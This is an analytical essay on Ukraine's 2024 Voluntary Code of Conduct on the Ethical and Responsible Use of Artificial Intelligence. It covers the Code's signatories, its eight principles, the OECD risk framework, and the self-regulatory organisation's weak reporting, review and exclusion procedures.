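# Ukraine's 2024 Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence

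## How the Code came about and who signed it

The Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (the Code) is a set of eight principles for companies that develop or use AI in Ukraine. Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw and SoftServe, adopted it on 16 December 2024. It has no legal force. *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2024) covers topics from risk management to intellectual property, but not national security or defence. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (the Ministry, or Mintsyfra in Ukrainian) leads the country's AI policy and treats the Code as preparation for a binding law modelled on the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

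The Code is a form of self-regulation, in which companies in an industry write rules for their own conduct and monitor compliance themselves. No law requires them to take part, and no public authority can fine them for breaking the rules. In the Ukrainian version, according to dev.ua's *Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply and 10 other IT companies have signed*, the state and civil society organisations advise the companies so that the rules fit both foreign practice and the AI law that Ukraine plans to pass. Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership, which would bring the EU AI Act with it, but the government could still choose when to legislate.

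### The roadmap and the White Paper

Debate about an AI law reached a wide public in Ukraine only in 2023. Some participants considered relying on existing legislation, such as the rules on personal data, instead of a special law. The Ministry's advisory expert committee on AI then drew up a roadmap for regulation, which the Ministry presented in October 2023. The roadmap was the basis for a longer document of June 2024, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* ("White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine"), for which Hordii Rumiantsev was responsible (Rumiantsev, 2024). The White Paper set out the Ministry's position and was open for comment for three months. It is not an official policy document under Ukrainian law, so its timetable was not binding.

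The plan has two stages. In the first, which Rumiantsev expected to last two to three years, the state offers companies tools and passes no AI law. The tools include a method for assessing a product's impact on human rights, a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting where companies test products against future rules), labels for AI systems, recommendations for particular sectors, and voluntary codes of conduct. In the second stage, Ukraine adopts its own counterpart of the EU AI Act, possibly with later starting dates for some provisions. Minfin's *Україна розробляє закон про штучний інтелект за стандартами ЄС* (2026) reported that the group drafting that law held its first meeting in June 2026. The Ministry calls this approach "bottom-up" because companies prepare before the obligations take effect.

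Rumiantsev's main reason for waiting was the state's lack of capacity. Rumiantsev argued that an AI law would achieve little without a regulator, because a discriminatory system keeps discriminating until someone with authority orders it stopped, and courts are too slow to do that. A regulator needs money and specialists. The British government planned to spend £10 million just on strengthening its existing regulators, and Rumiantsev thought Ukraine could not afford even a proportionate sum while at war. The technology was also new and changing fast, which made an early law likely to go wrong, and Rumiantsev wrote that it was better to learn from other countries' mistakes.

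Ukraine's reasons for eventually copying the EU's AI Act were partly diplomatic. At a meeting in April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova that candidate countries had no real alternative to writing the Act into national law. Ukraine could not wait until accession to start, because it had to have a supervisory body in place by then. But the officials did not insist on the EU's own timetable, which made a long preparatory stage possible.

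Rumiantsev also made a commercial argument. Companies that sell in many countries tend to build their products to the EU's stricter standard everywhere because running separate versions costs more, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". In a survey of AI companies working in Ukraine, 94 had their head office in the country and 125 had theirs abroad. Rumiantsev concluded that the industry mainly targets foreign markets, which is plausible, but the location of a company's head office is weak evidence of where its customers are.

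The capacity argument seems to me the stronger of the two arguments for delay, but it also exposes a weakness in the first stage.

A voluntary measure cannot stop a repeated harm that only an authority can stop. Rumiantsev conceded that non-binding recommendations were no substitute for a law, but wrote that "we do not currently have a better tool" (English translation in AGORA's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)*, 2024).

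Codes of conduct were meant to be slightly stronger than recommendations. Companies would sign commitments, and concern for their reputation would lead them to comply. Some kind of monitoring, perhaps periodic reports, would help. The Ministry offered to draft a code if the industry asked for one, but it did not want to set up a self-regulatory body itself or shape the culture from above.

### From nine companies to fourteen

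Nine companies made the first public commitment. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* is dated 24 September 2024, a Tuesday, which fits the Tuesday announcement in UNN's *9 Ukrainian IT companies sign a declaration*. If AGORA's date of 26 June for the White Paper is right, the three-month consultation had two days left on that day.

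Eight of the nine are easy to identify because they later signed the Code. They represented Grammarly, MacPaw, DroneUA, WINSTARS.AI, Gametree.me, YouScan.io, EVE.calls and Valtech. The remaining entry, listed third, repeats the name of Dmitriy Sofyna of WINSTARS.AI, with the post "CEO & Co-founder". This looks like a copying error for Andriy Kusyy of LetsData, who holds that post in the Code. The order of names supports this reading, because LetsData is also third in dev.ua's list of signatories, and the first nine companies on that list otherwise follow the order of the declaration.

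The nine said they intended to make "appropriate efforts" under eight headings, which became the Code's eight principles with little change, though the one on transparency lost the word "explainability". They also intended to send people to a drafting group and finish the Code within three months. The Code appeared eight days before that deadline, and by then LUN, BlueBird, SoftServe, Uklon and Preply had joined.

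Accounts of who led the work differ a little. In September the Ministry of Digital Transformation said publicly that the companies would develop the rules, with support from the Ministry itself, its expert committee on AI, and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian civil society organisation. The Memorandum of 30 June 2025, by which fourteen companies founded a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to support and monitor compliance, lists the same three bodies as the initiators of the Code (Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2025). These accounts can both be true, since the three bodies may have started the project and left the drafting to the companies. But no company or trade association is listed as an initiator, so the Code was less bottom-up than its label suggests.

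### The signatories

The table gives the original fourteen, with dev.ua's descriptions in shortened form and the representatives from the Code.

| Company | What it does | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | AI assistant for writing in English | Mariana Romanyshyn, area tech lead for computational linguistics |
| MacPaw | Software for Apple computers and phones | Volodymyr Kubytskyi, head of AI |
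| LetsData | Detects hostile information campaigns with AI | Andriy Kusyy, chief executive and co-founder |
| DroneUA | Drones, robotics and backup energy systems | Serhiy Malenkyi, director |
| WINSTARS.AI | Custom AI systems for businesses | Dmitriy Sofyna, chief executive of the R&D centre |
| Gametree.me | App for finding people to play games with | Bogdana Sydorenko, chief executive |
| YouScan.io | AI-based analysis of social media | Oleksii Orap, founder and chief growth officer |
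| EVE.calls | Voice technology and conversational AI | Oleksii Skrypka, chief executive and founder |
| Valtech | International digital services company | Dmytro Kozlovskyy, head of legal and partnership |
| LUN | Platforms for renting and buying homes | Denys Sudilkovsky, CBBO |
| BlueBird | Military radio electronics | None listed |
| SoftServe | Software development and consulting | Bogdan Stankevich and Oleh Denys, co-founders |
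| Uklon | Ride-hailing service | Serhii Hryshkov, chief executive |
| Preply | Online marketplace for tutors | Bohdan Krevskyi, head of finance |

Some of the companies sell AI as their product, while others, such as Uklon and LUN, use it as one component of a consumer service. BlueBird is an unusual member of the group because the Code does not apply to defence and dev.ua describes the company as a maker of military equipment. That exclusion would also cover any military work by DroneUA.

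The 14 signatories are also few compared with the 219 companies in the survey that Rumiantsev used. No government bodies signed either, although the OECD policy database's entry on the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025) presents the Code as guidance for both public and private organisations.

The most important companies missing from the signatories are the foreign ones whose large models many other products rely on. The White Paper had a separate plan for them. Rumiantsev proposed partnership agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Google, which together held about 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms, according to a December 2023 estimate from the research firm IoT Analytics. Under these agreements, Ukrainian civil society organisations would act as "trusted flaggers", sifting users' complaints about human rights violations and passing the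 well-founded ones to the company for priority treatment. CEDEM was one of two organisations that had agreed in principle to take on this role. Rumiantsev suggested that the four agreements could cover roughly 84% of likely violations, which assumes that harm is proportional to market share. None of the four companies signed the Code, so its commitments affect their models only indirectly, when a signatory builds on them.

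### Why they signed

The Ministry appealed to companies largely on commercial grounds. When it announced the declaration, it said that common standards would make firms more competitive and help them attract investment. Dev.ua's report on the Code also mentioned the trust of investors and partners. In the White Paper, Rumiantsev had argued more specifically that early preparation would cut legal costs, lower the risk of EU penalties and reassure foreign partners or donors who ask for evidence of responsible practice. These were forecasts for the whole set of first-stage tools, not for a code of conduct alone.

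The Ministry spoke publicly about safety. Its statement in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian IT leaders set standards for the use of AI* (2024) said the signatures confirmed that the companies would develop products that respect human rights. Dev.ua went further and wrote that citizens could now use the signatories' products "without risks". The Code does not support that claim because it contains no procedure for certifying a product as safe.

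The motive that officials and companies most clearly share is preparing for the coming law. Oleksandr Borniakov, the deputy minister of digital transformation, argued in Komersant Ukrainian's *Security and transparency* that abrupt moves could slow the industry, so companies should prepare before the law arrives. Volodymyr Kubytskyi, who signed for MacPaw, similarly argued in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ethics and responsibility* (2025) that businesses should write internal policies now that are compatible with later legal requirements.

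Kubytskyi also named a motive that the Ministry's announcements leave out. He said the new association of companies could become "an important partner of the state in shaping policy". The September declaration had already called for regulation that adequately considers domestic businesses' interests. Besides promising good conduct, companies that signed could thus prepare for the law and gain a better position to influence it, neither of which is improper.

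### Yieldy and the later joiners

All of the Code's fourteen original signatories except BlueBird also founded the SRO. The fourteenth founder named in the Memorandum is Yieldy, a Ukrainian company that develops software and introduces AI into business processes.

Yieldy is more likely to have replaced BlueBird than to be BlueBird under a new name. The two descriptions have little in common, and BlueBird Tech's *Our Company and SET University Sign a Cooperation Memorandum* (2026) shows that a military technology company was still using the BlueBird name in July 2026. BlueBird also remains on the Ministry's list of signatories. Yieldy is not on it, even though Komersant Ukrainian reported in July 2025 that all fourteen founders had signed the Code. A renaming would be possible if dev.ua had described the wrong BlueBird in 2024, and the missing representative makes that harder to rule out.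 Neither the Ministry nor the companies have explained the change.

Three more companies have since joined. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's Ukrainian text of the Code, *Добровільний кодекс поведінки з етичного та відповідального використання штучного інтелекту*, listed fourteen companies in July 2025. By July 2026 the Ministry's updated copy listed seventeen, including the new members Artellence, the mobile operator Vodafone Ukraine and Berta. It gives no joining dates. Since the Memorandum, applicants have had to show some real involvement in AI, such as an in-house team of specialists or working uses of their own systems. In June 2026 the Ministry still referred to fourteen companies, which matches the number of original signatories and of SRO founders but is three fewer than on its updated list.

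## What the eight principles ask of companies

Each of the Code's eight principles opens with a short, mostly general sentence about what signatories must do, followed by a list of measures that compliance "may include, but is not limited to". The lists contain 50 measures in total and nearly all of the practical detail. None of the measures is compulsory under the Code, so a company can accept a principle in full and choose other ways of meeting it.

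The Ministry of Digital Transformation publishes the Code in English and Ukrainian without stating which version prevails. The two match closely, but some differences affect how strict a commitment is. In English, for example, companies "must" follow the first six principles but "should" follow the seventh, on awareness building. The Ukrainian text uses *повинні* ("must") for the seventh too, so the weaker English verb is probably a translation error.

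The same principles apply to companies that develop AI and companies that only use it, and the duties cover a system's whole life, from planning to retirement. The Code defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a "user" as any individual who interacts with a service that runs at least partly on AI. This definition may exclude people who are affected by an AI tool but never interact with it, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter feeds into one.

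### Risk and safety

Under the first principle, a risk-based approach, companies must acknowledge responsibility for the AI systems they develop or manage and take steps to control the risks. Risk here means the likelihood of a bad outcome combined with its severity, and the emphasis is on human rights. The most concrete measures are:

- assessing a system's effect on human rights at different stages of its life
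- testing it for security risks and discriminatory bias before release
- preparing a crisis protocol
- giving staff up-to-date instructions.

The second principle, safety and robustness, covers the reliability of systems and the safety of their users. Companies can meet it by testing a system on varied tasks before deployment, protecting it with encryption and access controls, and training staff in cybersecurity. They can also set up a procedure for reporting, recording and fixing security incidents. The Code does not specify who should receive the reports, so a company could keep them internal.

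None of these measures sets a threshold, such as a required level of accuracy or a test result that would stop a release. A company that found serious bias in a system and released it anyway would still have complied with the testing measure, although it would probably breach the later principle on fairness.

### Privacy and intellectual property

Sixteen of the 50 measures concern privacy, far more than any other subject, but much of this repeats existing law. The opening sentence of the third principle commits companies only to handling personal data in line with "applicable" legislation. The Code defines this as Ukrainian legislation and the international agreements Ukraine has ratified, so signing the Code does not bind a company to EU data protection rules.

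Ukraine's data protection law dates from 2010. An older English version, CEDEM's *Law of Ukraine On Protection of Personal Data*, requires data to be accurate, not excessive, and kept in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It also covers the legal grounds for using data, notices to the people concerned, and deletion. A guide by the law firm Linklaters, last updated in May 2026, adds security measures, written agreements with outside processors, and a data protection officer for companies that handle sensitive data. The Code lists most of these duties as things that compliance "may include", but they remain compulsory because the Code does not limit national law.

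According to the Ombudsman's office, Article 8 of the law gives people the right to know how a company processes their data automatically and the right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. Some form of protection from automated decision-making is therefore already in force, although Sud.ua reports that a pending reform, bill 8153, would introduce it. The Code's measures are more specific than the current law. Companies can explain the logic and criteria of such decisions and tell people whether a human can review them.

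The Code also goes further than Ukrainian law by listing privacy impact assessments, which Linklaters confirms are not mandatory in Ukraine. It also lists designing systems with privacy in mind from the start and, where necessary, replacing names and other identifiers in datasets. It adds less on data leaks, where its measures cover only detecting, responding to and resolving a leak. They do not include notifying the authorities or the people affected, which Ukrainian law does not require either.

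Repeating the law can serve a purpose if companies take the Code more seriously than the law, which is conceivable here. Administrative fines reach only about €320, although repeated violations can bring higher ones, and companies seldom face fines because the Ombudsman has limited capacity. Criminal penalties exist, but convictions are rare.

The eighth principle, on intellectual property, also begins with a promise to obey the law. It covers copyright in software and training data, and who owns AI-generated content. Ukraine already has a right separate from copyright for output that a program generates without direct human involvement. It came into force on 1 January 2023 (Shtefan, 2025, *Sui Generis Protection of AI-Generated Outputs in Ukraine*). According to AIPPI's *Sui Generis*, the rights can belong to the person who started the process or to others with rights in the AI system, such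 as its developer or a licensee. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues, 2026) reports that protection lasts 25 years and that Ukraine has no landmark copyright or trade mark rulings on AI. Companies therefore have little guidance from the courts on how the law applies to training data.

The commitment to "ensuring the fair distribution of benefits derived from AI use" is more unusual. The Code does not define "fair" or say who should benefit, and it presents fair distribution as part of complying with existing law, so the commitment may add no new duty. It could be expensive if it meant paying the writers and artists whose work trained a model. A more practical measure is a system through which rights holders can report suspected infringements and get a response.

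### Fairness, transparency and human oversight

The Code adds most in its fourth, fifth and sixth principles.

The equity and fairness principle requires companies to design systems that avoid discrimination, bias and human rights violations, and to ensure that training data are representative. The listed measures include auditing datasets, appointing someone to oversee the system, and using data that reflect differences in gender, age, social status and place of residence. The requirements on training data are hard to meet for a company that builds on another firm's model, because it often has no access to those data.

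This principle also contains the closest thing to a ban. Compliance may include refraining from "widely prohibited practices" such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics), manipulating people's behaviour, and recognising faces in real time. These restrictions are in the optional list, but most such uses would probably also conflict with the duty to avoid human rights violations. The English version makes an exception only where the law "explicitly" permits the practice, while the Ukrainian version has a looser exception that applies wherever the law provides otherwise.

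The transparency principle requires companies to explain clearly what a system can and cannot do and to disclose the sources of its training data. Companies can tell users that they are dealing with AI, warn them that results may contain errors, and describe the types of training data in general terms without revealing confidential information. Such a description is weaker than the disclosure the principle requires, because it need not identify any source. These measures still go beyond the data protection law, which requires notices about people's own data but not about what a model was trained on or whether a customer is chatting with a machine.

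The Ukrainian version is somewhat stricter here than the English. It refers to *publishing* information about a system's abilities and limits, while the English refers to "providing" it. It also lists the use of labels without qualification and applies "where appropriate" only to developing new labelling methods, while in English the phrase covers both.

Human oversight and monitoring, the sixth principle, contains the Code's strongest right for individuals. Companies must make it possible for a human to review and correct a system's decisions, and must let users challenge decisions that have legal or other significant consequences for them. The duty also covers decisions that seriously affect human rights, democracy, the rule of law, or public health, safety or order. This is broader than Article 8 of the data protection law, which covers only legal consequences and does not specify human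 review. The right to challenge is in the principle's opening sentence, so companies cannot treat it as one of the optional measures. Those measures include complaint portals, regular reviews of each system, and a channel for employees to report unethical uses to managers.

The seventh principle, awareness building and leadership, concerns the industry and the public more than any particular product. Companies can help write standards, fund research, educate the public, and develop guidance for individual sectors. They can also work on intellectual property legislation, which gives them some of the influence over policy that MacPaw's Volodymyr Kubytskyi hoped for. Companies do all of this at their discretion and according to their capabilities, so a small company can reasonably do very little.

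### Discretion, contracts and defence

The Code lets companies decide which risk measures to take, which tests suit their systems, which cybersecurity measures are appropriate, and how often to review a system. Some of this freedom makes sense, because a writing assistant and a delivery robot need different tests, and a fixed list would soon be out of date.

Under the section on scope, signatories agree to implement the principles only "within the limits permissible" for them, taking into account confidentiality agreements, trade secrets, other contracts and their internal policies. An exception for contracts is understandable, since a software contractor may have no right to publish information about a client's system. But it is harder to defend one for internal policies, which companies write themselves and could in theory change to narrow their commitments. No provision clearly rules this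 out, though it would be a bad-faith reading, since signatories also promise to bring their AI policies into line with the Code.

The Code excludes national security and defence, which in a country at war leaves out some of the uses with the highest stakes. The boundary is also hard to draw for a signatory such as DroneUA. If it sold software that guides drones over farmland, and the army used the same software to find targets, the Code would cover the farming use but not the military one. It has no rule for products that serve both. The most natural reading is that the civilian version stays covered, but the company could still treat failures it discovered in military use as outside the Code, although they might be relevant to its civilian customers.

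### The OECD framework

How thoroughly a company should apply each principle depends on the system's characteristics and level of risk, "as defined by the OECD AI Risk Classification Framework". The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that sets widely used standards for AI policy. The Ukrainian version refers to risk as defined by the OECD but doesn't mention a framework. The OECD's policy database describes the Code as following the OECD's "risk-based approach".

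The closest match to the English name is the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which does not assign risk levels. It is a questionnaire with five parts: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. Its descriptive questions include who the system affects, whether users can opt out or challenge an output, and how autonomously the system acts. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) therefore classes the framework as a "Matrix", a scheme that describes AI systems along several dimensions.

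The OECD tried the framework on a credit-scoring system. The completed form records that people cannot opt out, that the system may affect equality and the right to property, that a disruption would affect essential services, and that the system has low autonomy, but it does not rate the risk as high or low. The OECD left a method for rating risk to later work and excluded measures for reducing risk, although a signatory needs guidance on both. In a survey that tested the framework, respondents answered the technical questions less consistently than those about people and economic context.

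The Code thus ties a company's effort to risk levels that the framework does not contain. The same OECD document partly fills this gap by listing three criteria that typically determine a system's risk: the seriousness and probability of harm, the number of people affected, and how much choice people have about being subject to the system. A company could use these criteria to rate its own systems, but the Code does not define the thresholds between risk levels.

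### A hypothetical example: suspending drivers

A hypothetical ride-hailing company uses an AI system that looks for signs of fraud and dangerous driving and automatically suspends drivers. The example does not describe Uklon, the ride-hailing service that signed the code.

Drivers interact with the company's app, so they are users under the Code. Losing access to work is a significant consequence, so they must be able to challenge a suspension. The system needs thorough treatment under the OECD's three criteria because a mistake costs a driver income, it covers every driver on the platform, and drivers can avoid it only by leaving.

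Some duties would exist without the Code. A company that tracks drivers' movements probably has to notify the Ombudsman, because Ukrainian rules treat location data as posing a special risk. Under the Ombudsman's guidance, the need to notify depends mainly on the category of data. Employment-related data is exempt, but the exemption may not help a company whose drivers are not employees. The statutory protection from automated decisions would also apply if a suspension changed a driver's contractual rights.

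The table compares what two companies might do under the six principles that bear most directly on the system.

| Principle | A diligent company | A company doing as little as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Studies the effects of wrongful suspensions before launch and allows automatic suspension only in urgent safety cases | Decides that the risk is low and its existing checks are enough |
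| Safety and robustness | Tests the system on faulty location data and false complaints from passengers | Runs a single accuracy test of its choice |
| Privacy and data protection | Carries out an impact assessment and explains the main grounds for suspension | Follows the data protection law and does nothing more |
| Equity and fairness | Checks whether some groups of drivers face more wrongful suspensions, and corrects the system | Trains the system on all past suspensions and calls the data representative |
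| Transparency | Tells drivers when they join, and again if it suspends them, that an automated system made the decision | Describes the system and its data sources briefly in the terms of service |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Has a trained employee with the power to reinstate drivers answer every appeal within two days | Provides a support form that an employee eventually reads |

The second company's approach to fairness is particularly weak. Data on every past suspension may represent the company's drivers well, but if managers used to suspend some groups unfairly, the system will learn to do the same. The company would then fail in its duty to avoid discrimination, and without testing for bias, the company and its drivers might not find out.

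The company could not abolish appeals and still comply with the principle, which includes the right to challenge. But it could make appeals nearly useless, because the Code sets no deadline and does not require the company to give reasons, use an independent reviewer or pay drivers for the days they lost. If a driver asked why the system had flagged the account, the company could refuse to answer on the ground that its fraud checks are a trade secret.

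A critic could reply that the Code requires effort to match the level of risk, and that such minimal effort does not. I think this is the better reading of the Code. But the company could defend its assessment that the risk is low, because the OECD framework provides no rating to contradict it. The separate test for annual compliance reports is even easier to meet.

### What the Code leaves out

The Code mentions generative systems as one type of application, but it has no specific provisions on the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It does not include tests for these capabilities, a point at which a company should withhold a model, or special protection for a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. A company could cover some of this under the Code's general measures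 on testing and cybersecurity.

This omission is understandable, since most of the signatories sell applications or services and none of the large foreign model developers signed. The omission would matter more if a company began training very capable models in Ukraine, because that company could sign the Code without promising anything specific about the models' most serious risks.

The Code also has other gaps that are relevant to its current signatories. It does not provide for independent audits of AI systems or compensation for people they harm, and it has no specific protections for children. Its examples of labelling cover chatbots and warnings about errors, but not AI-generated images or video. This omission is surprising because Ukraine faces hostile information campaigns, and one signatory, LetsData, specialises in detecting them.

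## How compliance is reported, checked and punished

The hypothetical ride-hailing company that does as little as possible would probably pass the Code's test of compliance. Signatories had six months to prepare after signing. After that, according to the Ministry's English text, compliance "will be considered achieved" if a company implements "at least one example of the principles" during the reporting period and describes it in its report.

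The current Ukrainian wording is no stricter. It calls for *мінімум 1 прикладу з принципів* ("a minimum of 1 example from the principles"), and nothing in the sentence suggests one example from each principle. The Code does not define "example", but the word most likely refers to the 50 measures listed under the principles. MacPaw seems to have understood it this way in July 2025, when it told Komersant Ukrainian that the Code contains practical examples of how to apply the principles. On this reading, the ride-hailing company's single accuracy test would be enough if it fell within the reporting period. Obeying existing law might also be enough, since one of the listed measures is to appoint someone responsible for personal data where the law requires it.

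The one-example test appears under the Code's "initial implementation phase", but the Code gives no end date for that phase and no higher threshold for later years. The test is also hard to reconcile with the final provisions, in which signatories promise to follow all the principles. If a driver's appeal went unread for months, the company could argue that it had already complied by testing its software. The Memorandum of 30 June 2025 (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) weakens that argument, because it does not repeat the test and allows sanctions for any breach of the Code. But neither document settles which rule prevails.

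### Private reports and public material

Signatories promise to produce two things every year: a compliance report shared "among Signatory Companies", and material for the general public about how they apply the Code, such as a blog about AI. The report must at least cover the measures the company took, any problems it met, and its plans, but the Code sets no minimum contents for the public material. A company could therefore admit a failure to the other signatories without telling the public.

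The Memorandum does not require companies to report publicly, although IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025) claims that it obliges each company to "publicly report" at least once a year. Companies submit their reports to the SRO's secretariat, and no clause provides for passing them on to the other signatories or the public. Whether companies see each other's reports, as the Code promises, may therefore depend on what the secretariat or the companies decide to circulate.

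### How the self-regulatory organisation works

Under the Code, signatories had six months to help set up an SRO, and the founders signed the Memorandum two weeks after that period ended. The SRO's highest body is the general meeting, in which every member company has one vote. It meets at least once a year, in person or online, and members can also vote electronically over a set period without meeting. More than half of the members must take part for a decision to be valid. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, so with fourteen members, eight companies make a quorum and five of those eight can pass a decision.

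The general meeting admits and excludes members, amends the Memorandum and the Code, and can dissolve the organisation. The companies can therefore tighten or loosen their own rules at any time.

The secretariat is made up of representatives of CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, a trade association of IT companies. It organises meetings, keeps records, handles communication and, most importantly, reviews the compliance reports. The Memorandum does not specify how many people each organisation sends or what happens if the two disagree about a report.

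Under the Memorandum, funding is to come mainly from international organisations, foundations and joint projects. It does not mention membership fees. The secretariat deals with donors and can use part of a grant for its own running costs, while the general meeting checks that the money is spent as intended. This means the reviewers do not depend on fees from the companies they review, but grants are temporary, and reports from seventeen signatories have to be read every year.

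A company can sign the Code without joining the SRO. It then has the same duty to report as a member and can be excluded from the Code on nearly the same grounds, but it has no vote. It can propose changes to the Code, which the members accept or reject. To become a member, a company must apply separately, provide a letter of recommendation from an existing member and sign the Memorandum. The published Memorandum names only the fourteen founders, although the SRO is supposed to update the list within 30 days of admitting a member. If that copy is current, the three later signatories are not members and have no vote.

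The Memorandum is inconsistent about who admits new signatories. Under clause 5.2, the SRO's members decide by electronic vote. Under clause 7.4, the secretariat has 30 days to check the application, decide whether to grant the status and inform the applicant. Both clauses describe a final decision, so it is hard to read the secretariat's decision as a first screening. This matters most when an applicant competes with an existing member, because a vote would let companies keep out a rival, which the secretariat has less reason to do.

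Admission is fairly easy. An applicant has to meet only one of four criteria, and one of these, according to dev.ua's *14 leading Ukrainian IT companies signed a memorandum*, is public activity such as taking part in conferences or hackathons. The application form includes a question about whether the company has an internal policy on ethical AI, but "no" is an acceptable answer.

### What a report contains

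Reports are due by 31 January and cover the previous calendar year, or the part of it since the company signed the Memorandum. The companies drew up the report template with the Ministry, CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association. The company first gives its details and describes how it develops or uses AI. It then lists the departments the report covers, or indicates that the report covers the whole company.

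The main part has the same form for each of the eight principles. The company marks whether the principle applies to it and, if so, enters the titles of the internal documents that govern compliance and the date it last reviewed each one. The form has no space to describe what the company did. For example, the ride-hailing company could enter "AI Ethics Policy" and a date in November under human oversight, and a reviewer would not learn whether anyone reads drivers' appeals.

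The IT Ukraine Association described the template as a way to evaluate how far companies have put the principles into practice. Document titles are poor evidence of that. Komersant Ukrainian's interview with MacPaw's Volodymyr Kubytskyi revealed more about the company's practice than the template would have. Kubytskyi said MacPaw was still working out how to let users of Eney, its AI assistant for Apple computers, delete everything the system had stored about them.

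The template also leaves out much of what the Code and the Memorandum call for.

| Content | The Code | The Memorandum | The template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures taken | Description of measures and tools | Measures and their results | Document titles and review dates |
| Internal controls | Not listed separately | Required | No field |
| Problems met | Required | Not listed separately | No field |
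| Breaches found | Not listed separately | Required, if there were any | No field |
| Plans | Required | Not listed | Section for the coming year |
| Confirmation by an outside party | Not listed | Not listed | Optional |

A company that fills in the template exactly as instructed may fail the one-example test, because the test requires a description of how the company implemented its example. The secretariat would be unlikely to penalise a company for using the official form, and the company could attach more information. But the mismatch suggests that nobody checked the template closely against the Code.

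The instructions also let companies leave out principles. A company lists only those it implemented or worked on during the year, so one that ignored transparency all year could leave that part blank. This seems inconsistent with another instruction, under which five of the principles, including transparency, should apply to every company. A company can mark the other three (privacy, fairness and human oversight) as inapplicable in certain cases. The template gives three such cases for fairness but does not make clear whether a company must meet all of them. One is that the company does not develop AI. If that were enough by itself, an employer that used a purchased recruitment tool to reject applicants could mark fairness as inapplicable, even though the Code covers companies that only use AI. The SRO can question such an answer and recommend that the company include the principle.

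### From a warning to exclusion

The secretariat reviews each report and can ask for more information. It then draws conclusions about the company's compliance and, where necessary, recommends improvements. The Memorandum sets no deadline for this review. It also provides for regular monitoring, which "may include" audits, but it has no rules on who carries out an audit, who pays for it, or what records and systems the auditor can see.

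If a possible breach is discovered, the SRO forms a commission of member companies to examine it, and the accused company can submit explanations and evidence. The secretariat can issue an official warning with a deadline for fixing the problem, and can demand corrective action and additional reports. A company's rights in the SRO can also be temporarily restricted, which has no effect on signatories that aren't members.

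The heaviest sanction is exclusion from the list of signatories. The secretariat asks for it when a company misses the deadline in a warning, ignores a demand for corrective action, or breaches the Code at least twice. A member can also request the exclusion of another member directly. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The secretariat notifies the company and gives the reasons.
2. The company has 20 calendar days to explain itself, plus time to correct the breach if correction is possible.
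3. The general meeting hears any explanation and votes.
4. The company receives notice of the decision, within 10 days under clause 6.6 or 30 days under clause 8.3.5.
5. The company has 15 calendar days from receiving the notice to appeal.

The same companies that voted for exclusion also decide the appeal, and overturning an exclusion can take more votes than imposing it. Five votes can be enough to exclude a company when only eight members take part. A successful appeal needs at least 51% of all members, which is eight votes out of fourteen, or seven out of thirteen if the excluded company no longer counts as a member.

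Neither the Code nor the Memorandum provides for a fine or any other legal penalty. An excluded company can keep selling the same product, subject to the laws that already applied to it. It loses the right to present itself as a signatory, which matters little if customers do not notice. The secretariat updates the public list of signatories, but the Memorandum does not require it to announce an exclusion or explain the reasons, so the public might see only that a name had disappeared.

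The procedure also gives no formal role to people affected by an AI system. A suspended driver could write to the secretariat, but the Memorandum does not require anyone to register the complaint, investigate it or reply. Only the secretariat and the member companies can start proceedings. This gap is surprising because CEDEM was already willing to handle such complaints about foreign AI companies.

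### The first reporting round

The first reports were due on 31 January 2026 and covered roughly the second half of 2025. Searches in Ukrainian and English found no published report from that round, no summary of results, and no announcement of a warning or an exclusion.

Companies may still have reported, since the system lets them do so in private. The available statements do little to clarify whether they did. CEDEM's *Annual Report 2025*, published in July 2026, calls the launch of the SRO "great news" and repeats that signatories must report every year. Its section on AI does not mention whether any had done so, although the report gives exact figures for CEDEM's training courses. However, the report covers 2025, and the deadline was not until January 2026.

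The Ministry's account from June 2026 is more telling because it summed up the whole voluntary stage. According to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026), the Ministry reported 90 applications to its regulatory sandbox and audits of 15 AI products by 23 experts. The only thing it reported about the SRO was that well-known companies had founded it. This would have been a natural occasion to mention results from the reports if there had been any worth showing.

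All fourteen original signatories were still on the Ministry's list in July 2026, so the SRO had probably not excluded any of them in its first year. It is unknown whether the secretariat sent private warnings. The next reports are due on 31 January 2027.

### The dispute over peer enforcement

Critics can point out that companies have weak reasons to punish one another. Some may be each other's clients, suppliers or future employers, and each knows that a strict precedent could later apply to itself. A small organisation also loses credibility if it expels a member as prominent as Grammarly or SoftServe. Companies that vote for exclusion must also be named in the minutes, which adds to the pressure against expelling members.

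Peer judgement can also be too harsh. One ground for exclusion is harm to the SRO's "reputation or interests", which is broad enough to cover a company's public criticism of the organisation. The Memorandum does not bar competitors of the accused from sitting on the commission or voting, nor does it bar the accused from voting.

The first argument for the system is that engineers who build similar products are well placed to recognise a weak test or an implausible excuse. Kubytskyi argued that companies needed a place to share experience and solve difficult problems together, and that is a reasonable use for such a body even if it never punishes anyone. Confidential reports could help, since a company is more likely to admit a mistake to its peers than to the press, but the template has no question about mistakes.

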